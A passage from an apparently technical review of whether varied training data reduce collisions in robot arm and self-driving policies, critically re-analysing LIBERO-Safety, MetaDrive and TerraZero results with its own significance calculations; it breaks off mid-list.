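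The choice of demonstrations changes if a separate program, called a safety filter, handles obstacle avoidance. *Intervention-Robust VLA* (Huang, Chang and colleagues, 2026) compares similar sets, each with the same number of demonstrations. Some demonstrations repeat one motion, some curve or shift left or right with nothing in the way, and some pass above or beside an obstacle. At test time, the filter alters any action that would bring the arm too close to an obstacle. The varied motions help the policy finish the task after the filter has pushed it off its usual path. On a real arm, this approach achieved safe success in up to 90% of attempts, against 0% for nominal policies. Varied motions without obstacles can therefore contribute to safety, although here they help the policy complete the task while the filter prevents collisions.

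A robot can also draw on skills from earlier training that its latest training data don't cover. *InfraVLA* (2026) reports two runs in which a mobile robot walked round an obstacle, although its latest training data contained no obstacle avoidance, and attributes the skill to pretraining. Two runs are weak evidence, but they are a reason to check a model's whole training history before concluding that it has never learned to avoid obstacles.

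### How variety could prevent accidents

The most direct mechanism is coverage. If training includes more of the states in which mistakes occur, the policy has fewer occasions to guess. Huang and colleagues give a simple condition for this. Let $p_{\text{use}}$ describe how often the robot visits each state in use, and let $p_{\text{old}}$ and $p_{\text{new}}$ describe the same for the existing and the added demonstrations. The distance $d$ adds up the differences between two such descriptions, so it is 0 if they are identical and 2 if they have no states in common. If a fraction $\beta$ of the final data is new, then

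$$d(p_{\text{mix}}, p_{\text{use}}) \le (1-\beta)\, d(p_{\text{old}}, p_{\text{use}}) + \beta\, d(p_{\text{new}}, p_{\text{use}}).$$

For example, if the old data are at distance 1.6 from real use, the new data are at distance 1.0, and each makes up half of the mixture, then the mixture is at most 1.3 from real use. The new demonstrations are sure to help if they are closer to real use than the old ones. Variety alone does not lower the bound, and adding 500 motions that the robot will never need could make the match worse. The inequality also compares only states, so a state counts as covered even if the action demonstrated there is bad.

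Variety can also stop accidental cues from predicting the right action. *CIVIL* (2025) gives the example of a robot that learns to find a cup by looking at the bowl beside it, because the two always appeared together. This works until someone moves the bowl. Varying the positions of the cup and bowl independently during training would make the bowl useless as a cue.

Xing, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies*, work out how strong such a cue is when a data set pools recordings from two laboratories. Suppose the laboratories have no camera viewpoints in common and no object positions in common. On a scale from 0 (no connection) to 1 (perfect prediction), the connection between viewpoint and position is

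$$\frac{4}{4 + C},$$

where $C$ is the variety of viewpoints and positions within each laboratory, measured in bits and added up. If each laboratory uses one viewpoint and one position, $C = 0$ and the viewpoint predicts the position perfectly. If each uses four equally common viewpoints and four equally common positions, each of the four sources of variety contributes 2 bits, so $C = 8$ and the strength falls to 1/3. More variety weakens the cue but can't remove it, because every viewpoint still reveals which laboratory made the recording. Removing it requires overlap, such as the same objects filmed from both laboratories' viewpoints.

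Xing and colleagues tested this on a real arm with the VLA $\pi_0$. When each of two objects appeared from only one viewpoint in training, the model tended to follow the viewpoint instead of the instruction, and it succeeded in only 20% of attempts after they swapped the objects' viewpoints. Adding demonstrations of a third object from both viewpoints raised this to 75%. Those demonstrations also added data, but quantity is probably not the whole explanation, because generating artificial views of the existing demonstrations raised success to 55% without new demonstrations. In simulation, adding viewpoints lowered success when each task had a different one. Going from 2 viewpoints to 10 reduced a smaller model's success on new pairings of task and viewpoint to zero.

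Some cues remain in the training data however much ordinary variety is added, because the robot's own behaviour produces them. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) describes a policy that learns to drive from recordings in which a dashboard light comes on whenever the driver brakes. The policy learns to brake when the light is on, which does not help it stop for a pedestrian. Recordings from more cities and more kinds of weather would not help much, because braking turns on the light in all of them.

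They also cite driving results in a realistic video game that link this kind of error to collisions. A policy that received the car's recent positions predicted the expert's actions better on recordings not used in training than one without them, but it averaged 6.49 collisions against 3.38 and drove about half as far. The results varied widely (standard deviations of 5.72 and 2.55), so the size of the difference is uncertain. *Feedback in Imitation Learning* (2021) attributes the error to limited data rather than confusion about causes. If that is right, enough recordings should eventually fix the problem. De Haan and colleagues instead recommend intervening, either by asking the expert what to do in chosen situations or by trying out policies that rely on different cues.

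### How small errors compound

Variety may help most after the first mistake. Suppose the kitchen arm chooses a wrong action with probability $\epsilon$ at each step on a demonstrated path and, in the worst case, gets every action wrong after the first slip. In an episode of $T$ steps, the expected number of wrong actions is

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left(1-(1-\epsilon)^t\right) \approx \tfrac{1}{2}T^2\epsilon \quad \text{when } T\epsilon \text{ is small.}$$

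This simple model shows the quadratic growth that *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2010) established in general. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) shows that if the robot can recover, so that each wrong action adds at most $u$ to the total cost, the extra cost is at most $uT\epsilon$. The table counts wrong actions as the cost and takes $u = 5$, as if the arm were back on track within five steps.

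| Error rate per step, $\epsilon$ | Steps, $T$ | Expected wrong actions without recovery | Upper limit with recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 100 | 4.9 | 0.5 |
| 0.1% | 200 | 18.8 | 1 |
| 1% | 100 | 37.2 | 5 |
| 1% | 200 | 114.3 | 10 |

Recovery greatly reduces the number of mistakes the arm makes, but it can't prevent the first slip. With an error rate $\epsilon$ of 1% per step, the chance of at least one slip in 100 steps is 63% whether or not the arm can recover. If the first slip breaks the bottle, only a lower $\epsilon$ would have helped.

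The lower limit also holds only if the error rate stays at $\epsilon$ in the states that the policy reaches by its own mistakes, and careful demonstrators rarely visit those states. One way to keep the error rate low there is to have an expert label those states, as in Ross and colleagues' method DAgger.

Errors can grow even faster when actions are continuous quantities such as joint movements. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) proves that in some problems the error grows exponentially with the length of the task. For instance, an error that grows by 5% per step is about 130 times as large after 100 steps. This holds however long the demonstrations are, so recording more of the same smooth expert motion does not solve the problem.

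Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues (2025), in *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning*, analyse two remedies. If the robot's motion is stable on its own, meaning that small disturbances die out, the robot can execute several predicted actions in a row instead of reacting at every step. Many arms are close to stable in this sense because a low-level controller holds them to the commanded position. In the worst unstable cases, no change to the learning method is enough and the data have to change. Adding random noise to the expert's actions during some demonstrations can be enough, because the recordings then show how the expert corrects small deviations. This very targeted kind of diversity covers the states just beside the expert's path, where a cloned policy's first errors lead, but would not demonstrate how to handle a bowl lying on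 its side.

Robots need separate demonstrations to learn to recover from larger failures. *RaC* (2025) treats recovery as a separate skill and collects demonstrations of it alongside ordinary ones. Because varied failures are hard to record on a robot, *EgoRecovery* (2026) films people recovering from them instead, which yields more than ten times as much usable recovery data per operator hour. *InfraVLA* reports that recovery data made performance worse when it came from staged starting points rather than from states its policy had actually reached.

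### The argument in five premises

These mechanisms support a plausible argument that diverse training makes robots safer, but the argument needs all five premises below. If one of them is false, diverse training could still make robots safer for some other reason. Experiments can test most of the premises directly. Whether a loss in task success is acceptable also depends on how bad a failed task and a collision would be for the people involved.

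1. Variation widens coverage, so that training includes more of the states the robot will meet. But variety can miss the states that matter, and variety tied to particular tasks can create accidental cues of its own.

2. A policy with wide coverage keeps avoiding hazards in new conditions. But a policy cannot keep a skill it never learned, and a very varied training set may contain no hazards at all.

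3. Safety on average in training carries over to the real robot. But training that averages over many simulators can accept frequent collisions in a few of them, and the real robot may resemble one of those few.

4. The loss in task success is acceptable. But training for the worst case, as He and Xu point out, wastes performance wherever the conditions are known or failure is cheap.

5. The new conditions resemble those that the developers varied. But developers can vary only what they have thought of, and an accident may begin with something they have not.

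## What the LIBERO-Safety experiments show

LIBERO-Safety bears most directly on the second premise, that a policy with wide coverage keeps avoiding hazards in new conditions. Cui and colleagues trained eight VLAs on varied demonstrations that include obstacles, then counted completed tasks and collisions, partly in conditions absent from the training data. They also trained two of the models on a tenth of the demonstrations, and in separate runs they used demonstrations without obstacles. They did not train the same model on a varied set and a uniform set of equal size, so the results don't show how much of the safety comes from variety.

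### Demonstrations from a planner

The training set contains 19,664 collision-free demonstrations, generated with a motion planner called cuRobo rather than by people steering an arm. A person specifies only a few key poses of the gripper relative to the object, such as just before the grasp, at the grasp, and just before setting the object down. The software picks one of several variants of each pose, fits it to the current scene and passes it to the planner. People check whether the resulting demonstrations complete the task and stay within limits, but they do not edit the paths.

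Besides appearance and layout, the software varies image noise and the arm's starting pose, which is chosen from a list of 500. It can also vary friction, but Cui and colleagues do not list it among the properties they randomised for the reported tests. Because every demonstration is safe, the arm probably learns little from them about recovering after it drifts too close to an obstacle.

The physical tests are divided into four suites. In the grasping suite, the arm must pick up objects by a suitable part. In the human interaction suite, it works beside a simulated person. In the tabletop suite, it moves objects past obstacles on a table. In the hand-avoidance suite, it must steer around a simulated hand holding an object in mid-air. Each suite has three difficulty tiers of five tasks each.

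Only the two easier tiers appear in training. That makes 40 training tasks with roughly 500 demonstrations each. The hardest tier changes something different in each suite:

- objects lie in new orientations (grasping)
- instructions have new wording (human interaction)
- obstacles have new shapes (tabletop)
- hands take new poses and hold new objects (hand avoidance)

These conditions are new only relative to the benchmark's own training set, since a model may have met something similar in pretraining.

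Each model attempts every task ten times, from starting states recorded in advance. Cui and colleagues repeat this for three training runs with different random seeds, the numbers that set the random choices made during training. Any violation, including too much gripper force, ends the attempt as a failure, so the success rate counts only safe successes.

### New obstacles and rotated objects

The table gives success rates in per cent, with the easiest tier first and the hardest second.

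| Model | Grasping | Human interaction | Tabletop | Hand avoidance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 6.0 / 4.0 | 4.0 / 0.7 | 13.3 / 12.7 | 0.0 / 0.0 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 50.0 / 1.3 | 68.0 / 68.7 | 65.3 / 40.0 | 61.3 / 42.7 |
| $\pi_0$ | 34.7 / 11.3 | 26.0 / 20.7 | 0.7 / 0.7 | 3.3 / 0.7 |
| $\pi_{0.5}$ | 78.7 / 35.3 | 84.7 / 83.3 | 58.0 / 56.7 | 55.3 / 51.3 |
| UniVLA | 37.3 / 10.7 | 46.7 / 22.0 | 38.7 / 34.7 | 18.0 / 19.3 |
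| VLA-JEPA | 60.7 / 16.7 | 81.3 / 59.3 | 52.7 / 49.3 | 44.7 / 46.7 |
| GR00T N1.5 | 57.3 / 13.3 | 69.3 / 68.0 | 53.3 / 48.0 | 50.7 / 49.3 |
| GR00T N1.6 | 64.7 / 19.3 | 74.7 / 73.3 | 55.3 / 52.7 | 50.7 / 50.0 |

Cui and colleagues write that success collapses almost completely in the hardest tier for several models. This fairly describes grasping, where even $\pi_{0.5}$ lost more than half of its successes. In the two obstacle-avoidance suites, however, new obstacles lowered success by at most 5.3 percentage points for every model except OpenVLA-OFT.

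This difference fits the fifth premise, that training helps when the new conditions resemble those the developers varied. The models had trained with many obstacles in many places, but in the easier grasping tiers, objects changed position on the table and were never tipped over. Still, a mug on its side may simply be harder to grasp. Testing this would require a model trained on rotated objects, and none of the eight was.

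The ranking of the models says little about training diversity. Cui and colleagues attribute the lead of $\pi_{0.5}$ to its pretraining, which mixes internet data with the planning of sub-tasks. But $\pi_{0.5}$ also had an advantage over $\pi_0$ in the final training. Both ran for 30,000 steps, with 256 samples per step for $\pi_{0.5}$ and 32 for $\pi_0$, so $\pi_{0.5}$ processed eight times as many. (OpenVLA processed more samples than either and did worst, so volume cannot explain the whole ranking.)

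A fifth suite tests whether two other models refuse dangerous written instructions. One refused 80% of openly harmful instructions but only 20% of those with a hidden trap, and the other refused 56% and 36%. Neither model was trained on the benchmark's demonstrations, so these results do not show the effect of training on them.

### Ten times as many demonstrations

The main evidence for the claim about safety comes from changing the number of demonstrations. Cui and colleagues trained $\pi_{0.5}$ on 50 demonstrations per task and on 500, then tested both versions in the hardest hand-avoidance tier. With the larger set, success rose from 48.9% to 51.3% and the collision rate fell from 12.7% to 10.0%. Movements also became slightly smoother, and the average time fell from 362.5 to 355.0 seconds. OpenVLA-OFT's collision rate fell more, from 20.0% to 11.7%, and its success rose to 42.7%.

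LIBERO-Safety concludes that "comprehensive state-space coverage across diverse trajectories is crucial" for avoiding violations. The experiment can't show this, because the number of demonstrations and their coverage changed together. Each extra demonstration adds a recording to learn from, but also a new layout, route and starting pose. Perhaps 500 demonstrations from 50 scenes would have lowered collisions just as much, or perhaps the new scenes caused the entire reduction.

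The smaller training set was also quite varied, with about 2,000 demonstrations across the 40 tasks. If the software drew starting poses at random from its list of 500, about 490 of those poses would already appear in the smaller set. Both versions of each model therefore had varied training, and the experiment mostly measures the benefit of adding more of it.

It would be fairly easy to vary the number of scenes while keeping the number of demonstrations fixed, since this software's planner can generate demonstrations to specification. One version of $\pi_{0.5}$ could train on 500 demonstrations per task from 500 different scenes, and another on 500 per task from only 50 scenes, with obstacles in both sets. Shi and colleagues made a similar comparison for task success, but LIBERO-Safety does not make one for collisions.

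### Could the fall in collisions be chance?

Even the combined effect of more data and more variety is uncertain for $\pi_{0.5}$. The results tables give percentages without the number of episodes, so any significance test has to assume one. The collision rate of 11.7% fits 35 collisions in 300 episodes, and the other three collision rates also fit whole numbers out of 300. Ten attempts at each of five tasks, with three seeds, would make only 150 episodes per condition, which cannot give 11.7% because 17 collisions would be 11.3% and 18 would be 12.0%. The success rate of 48.9% fits neither total.

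The following calculation, which is not from the paper, therefore uses both 150 and 300. It compares two collision rates, $p_1$ and $p_2$, with $n$ episodes each:

$$z = \frac{p_1 - p_2}{\sqrt{2\,\bar p\,(1-\bar p)/n}}, \qquad \bar p = \frac{p_1+p_2}{2}.$$

The denominator is the typical size of the difference that chance would produce if the two versions were equally safe. By convention, a $z$ above about 1.96 counts as statistically significant, because chance alone would produce a difference that large in either direction less than 5% of the time.

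| Model | Collision rate, 50 demonstrations per task | Collision rate, 500 demonstrations per task | $z$ with 150 episodes | $z$ with 300 episodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\pi_{0.5}$ | 12.7% | 10.0% | 0.7 | 1.0 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 20.0% | 11.7% | 2.0 | 2.8 |

The improvement in $\pi_{0.5}$ could easily be due to chance. The improvement in OpenVLA-OFT is borderline with 150 episodes and fairly convincing with 300, if the episodes are independent.

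The episodes are not fully independent, because they share tasks and training runs. If a task is especially hard for a model, its episodes tend to fail together, so they carry less information than the same number of unrelated episodes. A standard correction divides the number of episodes by $1+(m-1)\rho$, where $m$ is the number of episodes per task and $\rho$ is the correlation between outcomes within a task. With 300 episodes, 60 for each of five tasks, a correlation of only 0.05 would reduce the effective number of episodes to about 76 and $z$ for OpenVLA-OFT from 2.8 to 1.4.

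That example is probably too pessimistic for comparing two versions of one model. Both versions face the same tasks from the same starting states, so differences in difficulty partly cancel out. A paired test would account for this by comparing how often each version was the only one to collide from a given starting state. *From 12 to 200 Demonstrations* (2026), which studies how $\pi_{0.5}$ and three other policies improve with more data on a low-cost arm, uses such a test when two conditions share the same object placements. It also groups episodes into blocks and checks whether results differ between training seeds by more than chance. Cui and colleagues could apply the same methods to their records of individual episodes.

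The paper's results for the three seeds are another reason for caution about the gain of 2.4 points from ten times as much data. In the hardest hand-avoidance tier, the success rate of $\pi_{0.5}$ with full training had a standard deviation of 6.1 points across seeds, more than twice that gain. For a difference this small, random variation between training runs matters as much as the number of test episodes.

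Larger tests would help, but they would need hundreds or thousands of trials. *Physical AI* calculates that a test needs about 356 independent trials per policy to have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference between success rates of 60% and 70%. By the same method, detecting a difference between collision rates of 12.7% and 10.0% takes about 2,200 episodes per version. Results for single tasks are even less certain. *RoboLab* (2026), another simulated benchmark, estimates that a success rate near 50% is uncertain by about 30 percentage points in either direction after ten trials. It recommends at least 100 trials per task to resolve differences below 10 points.

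More attempts at the same five tasks would not show that a model avoids new obstacles in general. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026) argues that the number of objects, not the number of attempts, matters for claims about unseen objects. If each task in the hardest hand-avoidance tier has one new combination of hand and object, 300 episodes sample only five combinations, and a model might do well with those but badly with others.

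### Demonstrations without obstacles

A much larger difference appears when the training data contain no obstacles. Cui and colleagues tested two models without any training for the benchmark, and again after training on demonstrations that had no dangerous obstacles. The table compares these controls for $\pi_{0.5}$ with the runs that used 50 and 500 demonstrations per task. Its last two columns can be calculated from the other two. Some of the failures without a collision may involve another violation, such as too much force.

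| Training of $\pi_{0.5}$ for the benchmark | Success | Collision | Failure without collision | Success among episodes without collision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.7% | 75.7% | 23.6% | 2.9% |
| Obstacle-free demonstrations | 18.7% | 60.3% | 21.0% | 47.1% |
| 50 demonstrations per task, with obstacles | 48.9% | 12.7% | 38.4% | 56.0% |
| 500 demonstrations per task, with obstacles | 51.3% | 10.0% | 38.7% | 57.0% |

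OpenVLA-OFT shows the same pattern. It collided in 80.3% of episodes without training for the benchmark, 64.0% after obstacle-free training and 11.7% after full training with obstacles. For both models, learning the tasks reduced collisions somewhat, but most of the reduction came with demonstrations that showed obstacles and ways round them. The collision rate for $\pi_{0.5}$ fell by 47.6 percentage points between obstacle-free training and training with 50 obstacle demonstrations, then changed by 2.7 points between 50 and 500 demonstrations.

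These steps are not strictly comparable. Cui and colleagues state that all the controls followed the same test procedure, but the table of controls does not list the suite or tier. The $\pi_{0.5}$ runs with 50 and 500 demonstrations used only the hardest hand-avoidance tier. If the controls ran on scenes where collisions are more likely, part of the gap comes from the difference in test scenes.

The success rates in the main results limit how much of the gap could come from the choice of test. Every collision counts as a failure, so a model's collision rate can't exceed its failure rate. With full training, $\pi_{0.5}$ failed in at most 48.7% of episodes in eleven of the twelve combinations of suite and tier, while the version trained without obstacles collided in 60.3%. OpenVLA-OFT failed in at most 60.0% in the same eleven, while its version trained without obstacles collided in 64.0%.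 Both fully trained models failed more often in the twelfth, the hardest grasping tier, where the difficulty is a rotated object. So unless the controls ran only on that tier, training with obstacles made both models safer on the same tests, though by an unknown amount.

The cause of the gap is less certain than its direction. Cui and colleagues say only that the obstacle-free set lacks the dangerous interactions, and their table does not include its size or any measure of how varied its scenes were. If the set was also smaller or more uniform, that contributed to the gap too. The lack of hazards is still the most plausible main cause, because a policy trained only on direct routes has had no examples of detours to learn from.

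Results from another benchmark support this reading. *VLSA* introduced SafeLIBERO, which takes 16 tasks from the older LIBERO benchmark and puts everyday objects near the target or directly in the arm's path. Wilkinson, Fourney and colleagues (2026) found in *VLPSA* that the base $\pi_{0.5}$ policy avoided collisions in only 23.1% of episodes there. Its collision rate of 76.9% is close to the 75.7% in LIBERO-Safety, but the scenes differ, so this may be a coincidence. Both benchmarks place obstacles where collisions are likely, so neither rate predicts how often $\pi_{0.5}$ would hit something on an ordinary table.

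A small experiment on a real robot separates the effect of varied motion from that of hazard coverage more clearly. *One Demo is Worth a Thousand Trajectories* (2026) compares three policies for serving a cup. The first learned from the original demonstrations, the second also learned from artificial variations in free space, and the third learned from artificial variations that included obstacles. Each policy attempted the task once with each of ten difficult sets of obstacles. The policy trained with obstacles succeeded in all ten attempts, and the other two succeeded in none. Ten attempts per policy is a small sample, but a difference this large is very unlikely to be chance. The experiment measured task success, so it doesn't show how the other two policies failed or whether they hit anything with much force.

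For the kitchen arm, this suggests that a developer who has no demonstrations with obstacles should record some before adding more tablecloths, lamps or free-space motions. Fifty demonstrations per task may give most of the benefit, at least if they are as varied as the planner's.

### Which changes lead to more collisions

Cui and colleagues also changed the test scenes one factor at a time, using the fully trained $\pi_{0.5}$ on the easiest tabletop tier, where the obstacles are familiar and stationary. The last column is again what remains after subtracting successes and collisions.

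| Change to the scene | Success | Collision | Failure without collision |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (baseline) | 58.0% | 2.7% | 39.3% |
| Image noise | 58.0% | 3.3% | 38.7% |
| Starting pose of the arm | 60.3% | 4.7% | 35.0% |
| Camera viewpoint | 60.7% | 4.7% | 34.6% |
| Look of the scene | 60.0% | 2.0% | 38.0% |
| Layout | 56.3% | 6.3% | 37.4% |
| Unseen object | 56.7% | 3.3% | 40.0% |

A new layout more than doubled the collision rate but lowered success by only 1.7 points, so the success rate alone gives little sign that moving the objects mattered. This makes sense because a new layout, unlike a new texture, can require a different path. Training had included varied layouts, but this evidently did not remove the weakness.

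The evidence that a new layout increases collisions is only moderate. All the percentages in this table are consistent with 300 episodes per row, which would mean 8 collisions at baseline and 19 with a new layout. The same calculation as before then gives a $z$ of 2.2, above the usual threshold of 1.96. But layout is the largest of six differences, and the largest is often large even when all of them are due to chance. A common correction for six comparisons raises the threshold to about 2.6, which the layout result does not reach. The smaller increases for starting pose and viewpoint each have a $z$ of about 1.3.

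All seven rows come from the same fully trained model, so they show where it is fragile but not whether less varied training would make it more fragile. Finding that out would require running the same seven tests on a model trained on uniform scenes. If that model's collision rate rose from 2.7% to, say, 20% with a new layout, that would be strong evidence that varied training helps prevent collisions.

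### Taking the obstacles away

Cui and colleagues also tested whether the model responds to obstacles or merely repeats detours. If someone removes the bottle from the kitchen table, an arm that has memorised the detour will still swing round the empty spot, while an arm that uses the bottle's position can go straight to the plate. When the researchers removed every obstacle from the tabletop scenes, a condition they describe as entirely outside the training data, $\pi_{0.5}$ took the direct route.

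They attribute this to the scale and variety of the demonstrations, which they believe kept the model from relying on accidental patterns in the movements. If the behaviour is typical, it is encouraging, because a policy that skips detours when they are unnecessary has probably learned something about what they are for. It would also address the worry about accidental cues raised in the first premise.

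However, the result appears only as a figure of example paths, without a count of direct and indirect ones. There is also no comparison with a version of the model that had less varied training. Pretraining might already have taught $\pi_{0.5}$ to move directly towards objects. Or some demonstrations may have had an obstacle far enough to one side that the planner's path was almost straight, which would make the direct route less new than it looks. Repeating the test with the 50-demonstration version and counting the routes would distinguish between some of these explanations.

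### Failures without a collision

At baseline in the easiest tabletop tier, $\pi_{0.5}$ failed without a collision in about 39% of episodes and collided in less than 3%. Most of its failures therefore had causes other than hitting obstacles.

Cui and colleagues examined failed attempts and described two main causes. The first is poor movement. The arm stops when it could safely continue, or swings back and forth near an obstacle until time runs out. Sometimes it moves into a position from which its joints can't easily reach the goal. Cui and colleagues attribute these failures to the model planning only a few actions at a time, which makes its movements inconsistent over long stretches.

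The second cause is misunderstanding the instruction. A model told to pick up the black bowl next to the cookie box may make a stable, collision-free grasp of a similar-looking object instead. In the kitchen, the arm might bring the wrong person's cup. This would count as a safe failure, although the same mistake could be dangerous if the arm fetched bleach instead of vinegar.

The paper gives examples of both causes but no counts, so it is unclear which matters more or whether either became rarer with more data. The totals suggest that the two combined did not, since failures without a collision made up 38.4% of episodes with 50 demonstrations per task and 38.7% with 500. The planner, which knows the whole scene, completed 87.0% of episodes in the same tier and never collided. About 13% of episodes were thus too hard even for the planner, but a better policy might avoid the other failures,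 which make up about 26% of episodes.

### Is there a trade-off?

In the runs with 50 and 500 demonstrations, safety and task completion both improved, or at least neither got worse. The phrase "generalization-safety tension" suggests that a robot gains safety by giving up something else, but such a trade-off would have appeared as fewer collisions together with fewer completed tasks.

Part of that agreement is built into the scoring. Because a collision rules out success, the success rate is the product of two shares:

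$$P(\text{success}) = P(\text{no collision}) \times P(\text{success} \mid \text{no collision})$$

For $\pi_{0.5}$, the success rate is $0.873 \times 0.560 = 48.9\%$ with 50 demonstrations per task and $0.900 \times 0.570 = 51.3\%$ with 500. If the share of collision-free episodes it completed had stayed at 0.560, success would still have risen to 50.4%, so about 1.5 of the 2.4 points come from fewer episodes ending in a collision. The other 0.9 points come from completing slightly more of the collision-free episodes, whereas a more hesitant arm would complete fewer.

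The version trained on 500 demonstrations failed without a collision more often than the obstacle-free control (38.7% against 21.0%). This does not necessarily mean that training with obstacles made the robot more prone to halting, because an episode that ends in an early collision cannot fail by halting later. Among the episodes without a collision, success was higher after training with obstacles (57.0% against 47.1%). The uncertainty about which scenes the controls used applies here too.

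The scoring could still miss another kind of trade-off. LIBERO-Safety gives no credit for unsafe successes, so losing them would not lower the score. If obstacle training made the arm slower or more cautious in scenes where a light touch is harmless, some users might consider that a drawback.

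## Varied training environments and collisions in navigation, flight and driving

Cui and colleagues could not separate the effect of more demonstrations from that of more varied ones. This is easier in reinforcement learning, where a simulated car can practise for a million steps on one map or spread the same million steps over a thousand maps, so that only the variety differs.

Driving suits the question for other reasons too. Crashing is one of the main ways a car can fail, whereas a robot arm can also fail by dropping a bowl or fetching the wrong one. A car should not touch anything, so researchers do not have to decide which contacts to forbid. They can also test in thousands of scenes instead of five tasks. However, the simulated cars in these studies receive the positions or distances of nearby objects directly. An arm that has to find a bottle in a camera image faces a harder problem,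 so results from driving may not apply to it.

### From 100 training scenes to 100,000

In *Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play*, Cornelisse, Pandya and colleagues (2025) varied the number of training scenes. In self-play, one policy controls every car in a scene, so the surrounding traffic drives better as the policy learns. The scenes came from the Waymo Open Motion Dataset, a collection of nine-second recordings of real traffic. Each simulated car started where a recorded car had started and had to reach that car's final position. It earned 1 point for arriving and lost 0.75 each for colliding and for leaving the road. The simulation had no pedestrians, cyclists or traffic lights.

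They trained policies on 100, 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 scenes and tested them on 10,000 others. With 10,000 or more training scenes, they found no significant performance gap between familiar and new scenes, which suggests that there was a gap with fewer training scenes. The policy trained on 10,000 scenes collided almost as rarely in new scenes (0.44% of cars in the average scene) as in familiar ones (0.38%). Given the reported spread, chance alone would typically produce a difference of about 0.04 percentage points, so a difference of 0.06 is not unusual. A test of this size can detect much smaller differences than LIBERO-Safety could.

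The 0.44% collision rate somewhat understates the risk because many of the cars start right beside their goals and only have to stay put. Among cars that had to drive more than two metres, 0.5% collided. At that rate, a car crashes about once every 30 minutes (9 seconds divided by 0.005). This is far worse than a human driver, although the simulator counts even the lightest touch as a collision. In about 9% of the test scenes, at least one car failed in some way.

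Cars can keep driving after a collision here, so a high success rate does not imply few collisions. In the average test scene, 0.19% of cars missed their goal, and 0.14% missed it without colliding or leaving the road. The remaining 0.05% missed it after colliding or leaving the road. Since 0.44% of cars collided, nearly nine in ten of those must have reached their goal.

The policy also did much worse at a task that was rare in training. Fewer than 2% of the cars in the training data had to reverse or make a U-turn. Cornelisse, Pandya and colleagues took 13 test scenes with 27 cars, in which the policy had performed perfectly, and moved every goal behind its car. The average share of cars that reached their goals fell from 100% to 53.5%, and the share that collided rose from 0 to 10.0%, which is only two or three of the 27 cars. Most of the cars that didn't reach their goals had neither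 collided nor left the road, so unfamiliar goals led mainly to safe failures. After 15 minutes of further training on the same 13 scenes, every car reached its goal, but this doesn't show how the policy would handle other goals behind the car.

### Fewer crashes on unseen maps

An older simulator gives clearer evidence about collisions. Li, Peng and colleagues (2021), in *MetaDrive*, generated road maps by randomly joining blocks such as curves, ramps, roundabouts and intersections, then added traffic that followed simple rules. They trained policies on different numbers of maps, using two standard reinforcement-learning algorithms, PPO and SAC, and tested them on maps not used in training. The crash rate was the share of episodes in which the car hit another vehicle. They repeated every experiment with five random seeds.

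A policy trained on a single map did well on that map but much worse on new ones. With both algorithms, training on more maps sharply reduced the crash rate on new maps and raised the success rate. Because a crash ended the episode, part of the rise in success came from the fall in crashes.

A second experiment added traffic cones and broken-down vehicles to the road. The car could continue after a collision, but each step in a collision added 1 to its safety cost. Policies trained on few maps had a low cost on those maps but a high cost on new ones, so a developer who checked only the training maps would have considered them safe. More varied training narrowed the gap.

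Such experiments depend on the test maps being new. Tetteh and Fleming found that a default setting in MetaDrive can put training scenes in the test set. The simulator picks a scene by dividing the seed by the number of available scenes and taking the remainder. With the default of 100 scenes, the seeds reserved for testing, 10000 to 10019, produced scenes 0 to 19, which were in the training set. Two methods then looked equally dangerous, with catastrophes in about 40% of episodes. Tetteh and Fleming raised the number of scenes to 10,000 and report that this solved the problem. By the formula they give, however, the same seeds would still produce scenes 0 to 19, so the fix works only if training did not use those scenes.

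### Synthetic roads and real ones

More variety may not help if it is the wrong kind. Li, Peng and colleagues also trained policies on generated maps and tested them in 100 traffic scenes recorded by Waymo. Adding more generated maps did not improve performance in that test. In another experiment, they kept the training set at 100 scenes and changed only the proportion of recorded ones. Policies trained on more recorded scenes succeeded more often in the recorded test. *TrafficGen* (2022) reports a similarly poor success rate in real-world scenes after training on MetaDrive's generated maps. These results fit the fifth premise, that the new conditions must resemble those the developers varied.

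Newer results show that training on synthetic roads can be enough. In *TerraZero*, Wu, Rangesh and colleagues (2026) trained five self-play policies on maps from different sources. The largest source had about 487,000 Waymo scenes, and the smallest had five synthetic towns from the driving simulator CARLA. They tested each policy on Waymo scenes and in four cities, using roughly 100 scenes for each policy in each test setting. Their safety score, which runs from 0 to 1, is the worst of four ratings: collisions, staying on the road, driving in the right direction, and time left before a possible collision.

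The policy trained on five synthetic towns scored 0.722 on average, and the best of the five policies scored 0.740. Scores depended much more on the test city than on where the policy was trained. All five policies did poorly in Las Vegas, where the average was 0.544, while the other cities averaged more than 0.8. A large disadvantage from training on the synthetic towns is unlikely, but the test is too small to rule out a modest one. If each scene were scored as pass or fail, a test with about 500 scenes per policy could miss a true difference of around 0.05.

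Collision rates, reported separately, support the same conclusion. In a test where one policy controlled all the traffic in Waymo scenes, the collision rate was 0.6% after training on Waymo maps and 0.7% after training on maps from another collection, nuPlan.

Variety means different things in TerraZero and MetaDrive, which may be why their findings seem to conflict. For each episode on a map, TerraZero's software changes the number, size and handling of the vehicles and the timing of the traffic lights, and adds construction zones, crashed cars, parked vehicles and jaywalking pedestrians. Five towns can therefore yield a practically unlimited number of traffic situations, so counting maps greatly understates the variety. TerraZero's policies also trained with far more computing power than MetaDrive's, which could explain part of the difference in findings.

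Wu and colleagues, most of whom work for Applied Intuition, which built TerraZero, credit the randomisation for the even results. That is plausible, but all five policies were trained with randomisation, so comparing them can't show how much it contributed. A more direct test would be to train another policy on the same five towns with fixed traffic and count its collisions.

### Training among bad drivers

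Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*, relied even more on varied traffic. Their simulator, Gigaflow, has only eight synthetic maps with 136 km of road between them, which they stretched, skewed and flipped into 128 variants. Up to 150 vehicles share a map, all controlled by one policy. In every episode, the software varies:

- the size of each vehicle, from 0.8 to 7 metres long
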